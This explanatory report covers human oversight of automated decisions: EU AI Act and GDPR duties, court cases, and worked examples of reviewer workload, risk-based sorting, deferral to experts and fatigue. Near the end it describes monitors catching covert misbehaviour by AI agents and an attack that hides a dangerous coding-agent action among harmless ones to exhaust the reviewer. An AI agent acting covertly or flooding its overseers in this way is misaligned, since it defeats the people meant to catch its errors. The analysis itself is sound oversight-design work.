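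The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the provision, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

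- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Most of this list matches the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, such as power over the outcome and knowledge of what is going on. The item on automation bias is weaker because it requires only awareness, which was of limited help to the students in Skitka's experiment.

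The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

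An organisation needs its reviewers to have competence, authority and attention. Article 26 covers the first two, but it covers attention only if "necessary support" includes enough time. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An insurer with 1,200 decisions a day could assign them all to one well-trained doctor with full authority to overrule the system. On paper, the doctor would have everything the article lists, but would have only 18 seconds for each decision.

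A regulator could still object that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed. This seems the most natural reading of Article 14, but that article governs how the provider designs the system, and the provider may have no say in how many reviewers the insurer hires. The regulator would also have to prove that 18 seconds is too short for this kind of decision.

Deployers can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer and calling the system only advisory. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

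### Two people for each biometric match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches passing faces against a list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. One of them may be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory note in the law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

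The word "separately" matters a great deal because it affects how many errors get through. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches a day and each verifier recognises 90 of them. If the two work independently, about one false match a day gets past both. If the second trusts the first, as the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* trusted each other, ten get past both.

Two checks also take twice the time. If the deployer hires no one else, each verifier has half as long per match and will probably miss more. In this example, two hurried verifiers still do better than one careful one if each catches more than about 68 percent of false matches, because both would then miss the same false match less than about 10 percent of the time (0.32 × 0.32). This assumes that they make mistakes independently, but two people who look at the same blurred image may well be fooled by the same resemblance.

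The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the areas where a false match can do the most harm. Police still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded footage.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The oversight duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules without changing Articles 14 and 26.

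| Systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The first two dates also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Other systems already on the market at the starting date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could install a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet the Act's oversight duties, unless its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to keep old systems, which may be worse than new ones.

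### When a score is already a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

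An obvious way to avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions is to have a person sign them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA asked what data it held on her and how it had scored her. The company explained its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

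The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

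The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. This matters for small decisions, which people rarely contest.

The case involved two companies, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when an employee approves the output of the employer's own system. But Europe's data protection authorities have long held that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Cigna's batches of signed denials would probably not meet that standard.

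In less clear-cut cases, token reviews are hard to tell from real ones. The court didn't set a percentage for how often a lender must depart from the score, and careful reviewers may rarely disagree with a good score. Review times and whether reviewers catch planted errors would be better evidence, but Article 22 doesn't require organisations to use either.

Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, but the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft of the member states' position appeared to drop the amendment. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their position in October 2026 and that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own.

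### South Korea, Vietnam and Malaysia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 34, companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or lending, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also manage risks, prepare explanations of the results and keep records of what they did. The article doesn't specify how many cases a supervisor may handle or how good the supervision must be.

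Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence followed on 1 March 2026. It requires that people keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in all their decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must design them for human supervision and intervention. But the law doesn't specify how many decisions anyone must examine, and a person with a stop button can in theory intervene in any of a million decisions a day without examining each one.

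Malaysia has proposed a right to human review. Such a right limits the workload because reviewers look only at the decisions that people challenge. If people challenge one decision in a hundred, a system that makes 12,000 decisions a day generates 120 reviews, which one reviewer can do properly at three minutes each. The other 11,880 decisions get no human check and, as at Cigna, may include many that people could have challenged successfully. A right to review also needs a deadline and enough reviewers, or the queue will lengthen as requests increase.

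### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that experiments suggest people do badly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. If the oversight doesn't work, the requirement gives false reassurance. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person is nominally in charge, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

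In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score from a secret commercial formula that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion helped make the tool acceptable, although the court had no measurement of how well judges correct the tool's errors.

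Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and present evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Earlier sections include some evidence of the kind Green asks for. The Swedish breast screening trial, for example, tested a particular combination of radiologists and AI. But a company that proposed to control coding agents through permission prompts would have to explain why testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

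The test can be inexpensive because it needs few planted errors. Suppose a law required reviewers to catch at least 80 percent of serious errors at their planned workload. Reviewers who caught exactly 80 percent would find all 14 errors planted in a test only about 4 percent of the time. A perfect score is therefore fairly strong evidence that reviewers catch more than 80 percent, provided the planted errors resemble real ones and the reviewers don't know which cases are planted. An agency that later doubled the workload would have to repeat the test.

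Deciding what to do while the evidence is missing is harder. Green's rule would keep the algorithm out, which is right if the existing process works tolerably well. But officials who decide without AI also make mistakes, and people may wait months for their decisions, so an unproven system could still be an improvement. The agency should therefore compare the proposed combination of person and machine with the current process rather than with perfect decisions. A small trial with full review would often be a sensible compromise, since there would be little evidence to collect if the system were never used.

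### Madeleine Elish and the "moral crumple zone"

A weak mandate can also harm the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

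One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that it was closed, and early accounts put much of the blame on them instead of on the panel's design.

The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits this pattern. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault for not watching the road, but people are bad at long, uneventful monitoring,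 and Uber had chosen to depend on one person to do it.

Some people who are blamed for an automated error could have prevented it. The Alabama lawyers who filed invented citations, for example, could have looked them up in minutes. Whether blame is fair depends on what the reviewer could realistically have done, which depends partly on how many other cases they had that day. An employer that assigns 1,200 decisions to one doctor should bear most of the responsibility for what the doctor misses.

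The AI Act reduces this risk somewhat by putting its duties on providers and deployers. An employee assigned to oversight doesn't become liable under the Act for missing an error. But the employer can discipline that person, and other laws or professional rules may apply. Without a record of the workload, the employee will find it hard to show that careful review was impossible.

### Why a named reviewer can still help

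The best reply to Green is that a legal duty gives people something to enforce. California's requirement of a proper individual review didn't produce careful reviews, but it let the patients who sued Cigna argue that the company had broken the law. If the law had let software deny claims by itself, they couldn't have made that argument about doctors signing denials in batches.

Records that name the reviewer also help outsiders detect overload. Reporters could find out how many denials a single Cigna doctor had signed because the company's records linked each denial to a doctor. The AI Act requires biometric identification systems to be able to log who verified each match, so an inspector could calculate how many matches each person confirmed in an hour. Extending this requirement to other high-risk systems would make sense.

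A named person with real authority to change a decision also helps the individual it affects, who can present facts the system lacks. This works even if reviewers are poor at finding errors unprompted, because the person who appeals tells them where to look. Green's criticism is therefore much stronger against the claim that reviewers will catch most errors than against a right of appeal.

Workload rules could enter European law without another amendment to the Act. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission's guidelines to cover deployers' duties under Article 26 as well as the design rules, and requires the Commission to request technical standards for both. The Commission can use the guidelines to explain what "effectively" and "necessary support" mean in practice. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignored them would have to explain why.

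Providers could already limit reviewers' caseloads. Article 14 lets them specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. A provider that had tested its system at 100 cases per reviewer per day could make that the maximum, much as manufacturers' instructions set the daily limits for smear-reading machines. The deployer could still choose whom to hire but could not give each reviewer 1,000 cases a day. Few providers will want to set such a limit voluntarily, because a competitor could promise customers that one reviewer can handle ten times as many cases. A standard that required every provider to test and publish one would remove much of that advantage.

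## Three review schemes compared on the same workload

Under the EU's AI Act, organisations can largely decide how their reviewers divide their time. In the illustrative example below, the same ten people catch between 15 and 56 errors a day, depending on that choice.

An AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Ten reviewers each have six hours a day to examine decisions carefully, or 3,600 minutes in all. They could check everything, check only the cases that software ranks as riskiest, or check slightly fewer of those and add a random sample of the rest.

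| | Check everything | Sort | Sort and sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 10,000 | Riskiest 600 | Riskiest 500, plus 100 random others |
| Time per case | 21.6 seconds | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Errors in the full or risky group | 100 | 70 | 65 |
| Detection rate | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 15 | 56 | 52 |
| Errors that get through | 85 | 44 | 48 |

The numbers are invented, but real results suggest they are not implausible. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared among routine prompts, and AI-supported screening in the Swedish trial found about 80 percent of breast cancers.

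If the reviewers only sort, 44 errors a day get through. They examine 14 of these cases but miss the errors, and nobody looks at the other 30. The organisation learns nothing about those 30, because every error it records comes from the 600 risky cases.

Adding the random sample means the reviewers catch about four fewer errors a day. To make room for it, they skip the 100 least risky of each day's 600 cases, and those 100 contain five errors. Over 30 days, they examine 3,000 random cases instead. Each day's 9,500 lower-risk cases contain 35 errors, so the 3,000 contain about 11, and the reviewers recognise about nine of them.

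### What nine errors a month are worth

If reviewers detect 80 percent of errors, finding nine in 3,000 cases implies that about 36 errors a day fall outside the risky group. The true number could be from about 16 to 68, but an organisation that only sorts cases by risk has no estimate of it.

The monthly sample also helps managers tell whether the AI has improved or the sorting has got worse. Either could reduce the number of errors caught among the risky cases from, say, 52 to 30 a day. If the AI now makes 42 percent fewer errors of every kind, reviewers will find about five errors in the sample. If it makes as many as before but the software sorts fewer of them into the risky group, they will find about 16.

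The errors in the sample may also share a feature, such as a type of customer that the software wrongly treats as safe. If fixing this moves about five more errors a day into the risky group, the extra catches make up for those lost by spending review time on the sample.

All this assumes that reviewers spot errors as well in the random cases as in the risky ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value of a second check depends on how often it misses the errors that the first check missed. If the reviewers rely on the same incomplete file as the sorting software, they may recognise only 40 percent of the errors it overlooked. They would then find four or five a month instead of nine, and the organisation would underestimate the problem by about half. Reviewers of the random cases should therefore have information that the software did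 not use.

### The assumption that decides the ranking

Sorting catches more errors than checking everything if

**share of errors in the risky group × detection rate in careful review > detection rate at a glance**

In the example, that is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, compared with 0.15. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Check everything | Sort | Sort and sample |
|---|---|---|---|
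| None | 15 | 56 | 52 |
| A glance catches 40% of errors instead of 15% | 40 | 56 | 52 |
| Careful review catches 40% instead of 80% | 15 | 28 | 26 |
| The riskiest 600 cases hold 15 errors instead of 70 | 15 | 12 | 11 |

Only the last change reverses the ranking, so the ranking depends on how good the sorting is. The sorting doesn't have to be very good, since it wins once the risky group contains 19 errors, and a random selection of 600 cases would contain six on average.

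The sorting in the Swedish trial did much better than that. About 7 percent of the scans got the highest risk score, and these contained 85 percent of the cancers that radiologists found. But as the Norwegian data showed, such sorting looks better than it is when it is judged only by the errors reviewers catch. Checking a random sample avoids this because it includes cases the software rated as safe.

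False alarms can also make the sorting less useful by leaving reviewers less time for each flagged case. To produce a risky group of 600 cases that includes 70 errors, the software must flag 70 percent of the harmful decisions but only 5.4 percent of the harmless ones. If it flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones, the group would grow to 1,060 cases and the reviewers would have 3.4 minutes for each.

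Jarmak (2026) warns about this problem in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, but also cites an experiment in which concentrating human attention worked. Kale and colleagues had people review only the AI agent actions that an automated monitor had flagged. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, this detected about 15 percent more misbehaviour than having people oversee everything. The agents were in a test of covert misbehaviour, so the gain could be quite different in ordinary work.

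The quality of careful review doesn't change the ranking here, but it greatly affects how much review an organisation needs. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates the share of cases that people must review for a system of AI agents to reach a given reliability. When it lowers the assumed success rate of reviewers from 90 to 80 percent, the average share rises by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 review policies it considers require people to review every case.

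An AI's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much people must review. Wang and colleagues report, from the same research, that people had to review 39.2 percent of cases with one system and 29.6 percent with another to reach the same target, though the two systems were almost equally accurate. One likely reason is that some systems' errors are easier to single out than others'.

### Which risky cases to review

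Reviewers can catch more errors by spending six minutes on a less risky decision if its errors are easier to recognise. Suppose one decision has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, but reviewers recognise that kind of error only 30 percent of the time. Reviewing it catches 0.06 errors on average. Reviewing a decision with a 10 percent chance of being wrong catches 0.09 on average if reviewers recognise that kind of error 90 percent of the time.

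*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each case by multiplying its risk by how easily someone can correct the error and how much harm it would do, then dividing by the time needed. The method was tested on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong, and there was time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 wrong answers that could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 102 when the ranking also considered correction and harm. Almost all the answers that either method selected were wrong, so the gain came from selecting errors that could be corrected, rather than from selecting more errors.

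The test used fixed rules to decide which answers were correctable, and no human reviewers took part. It gave no credit for blocking a wrong answer without correcting it, although a reviewer who stops a harmful payment has done the most important part of the job. The better-scoring method also never selected answers that overstated what the evidence covered, because these were hard to correct. An organisation that ranks cases this way could leave a category of errors unreviewed for years, which is another reason to keep reviewing a random sample.

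Some cases deserve review even if the software rates them as probably safe. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions but send irreversible or unfamiliar ones to a person. This gives some protection against errors that look safe, since an action's reversibility doesn't depend on its risk score.

### Twice the volume with the same staff

Suppose the system now makes 20,000 decisions a day, 200 of them harmful, and the ten reviewers still examine the riskiest 600. If those 600 include half of the harmful decisions, the reviewers catch 80 of the 100. The share of all harmful decisions caught falls from 56 percent to 40 percent, and the number that get through rises from 44 to 120.

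But each reviewer now catches 43 percent more errors, because the riskiest 600 cases out of 20,000 are riskier than the riskiest 600 out of 10,000. A manager who judges reviewers by how many errors they catch would conclude that oversight had improved. To keep catching 56 percent of errors, the organisation would need 20 reviewers to examine about 1,200 cases a day. The random sample could stay at 100 cases a day and still estimate the error rate about as precisely.

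### Where to use the experts

Now suppose the reviewers pass 50 difficult cases a day to senior experts, who need 15 minutes for each. That takes 12.5 expert hours, slightly more than the 12 hours available from two experts working six hours each. Three experts would each be busy about 70 percent of the time, which leaves some room for cases that arrive together.

If those hours come out of the same 3,600 minutes, the reviewers can examine only 475 risky cases instead of 600 and will catch five or six fewer errors. Escalation then catches more errors overall only if the experts find more than that number among those the reviewers would have missed. With sorting alone, the reviewers miss 14 errors a day, and some of these will look so normal that no reviewer will escalate them.

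In machine learning, the problem of choosing which cases to give to people is called "learning to defer". Software estimates whether the AI or a person is more likely to be right about each case, then assigns the case accordingly. If one expert is better than everyone else at everything, the simplest version gives that expert all the cases, which is more than one person can review.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore give each person a maximum number of cases. Their method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each person is to judge each case correctly, then finds the best assignment for a whole batch at once. A small example with invented numbers explains why the whole batch matters:

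| | Chance that the expert is right | Chance that the junior is right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 50% |

If each can take one case, giving the expert case 1 yields 1.45 correct decisions on average (0.95 + 0.50), while giving the expert case 2 yields 1.80. The expert should take case 2 because expertise makes a bigger difference there, even though the expert is more likely to be right about case 1.

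Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications that software had flagged as possible fraud, using simulated teams of nine analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average and was significantly better than a rival method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random. The gain is modest, and real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones.

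This kind of assignment can also make the best people look bad, because they get the hardest cases and so make more mistakes. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some random cases so that they can be compared fairly. The random sample in the example could also be used for this, although 100 cases a day contain too few errors to compare ten people quickly.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) also looks for cases where a person's opinion would improve the final decision, rather than cases where the AI is merely uncertain. Its method did better on average than two versions of learning to defer, whether people could review 5 percent or 50 percent of cases.

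### A reviewer who tires

So far, we have assumed that the sixtieth case of the day is as likely to get a good review as the tenth. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose performance declines as the number of reviews grows. An automated guard scores the risk of each of 125 actions by a coding agent and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20 percent at the 65th review.

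| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything makes the system less safe because harmless requests tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Still, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 should get 80 of the 125 actions, more than three times the number they can review without tiring. The best number is this high because the guard is poor at recognising danger in this difficult set, and even a tired reviewer catches some of what it would let through. A better guard would make it safe to escalate less.

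As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be safest. Turan was also the only person who labelled the actions, and three AI reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which were dangerous.

The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, which is far too optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, a smaller share than Turan's simulated reviewer catches when exhausted. If real reviewers are that poor at the start, sending them fewer requests will prevent fewer misses than the simulation suggests.

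An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a dangerous action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalates 88 percent of routine actions lets the attack succeed 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalates 26 percent stops the attack every time until there are about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeds about 80 percent of the time against either guard. Escalating less delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, so an organisation would also need to limit how many requests one source can generate.

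A fixed share is a crude rule, since a reviewer can handle more requests in the morning than late in the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that counts how many cases a person has already reviewed and adjusts what it sends next. It might give a difficult image to a fresh expert but let the AI classify a similar one later.

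The study compared FALCON with four other methods on image classification, measuring average accuracy across different divisions of work between the AI and the expert. When the expert stayed accurate throughout, FALCON beat the next best method by 0.8 percentage points. When the expert tired quickly, the margin was 5.0 points. These figures are for versions trained on the particular fatigue pattern being tested. The experts were again simulated, every case tired them equally, and they recovered only between sessions.

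Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. FALCON still came out ahead, although the test applied this curve to images of colon tissue. In the example of 10,000 decisions, each reviewer who sorts first examines 60 cases a day. If their detection rate started at 80 percent and fell at the same pace as the radiologists', they would catch about 53 errors a day instead of 56. That loss is small compared with the effect of poor sorting, but it could be much larger for reviewers who check everything, since each would have to review 1,000 decisions a day.
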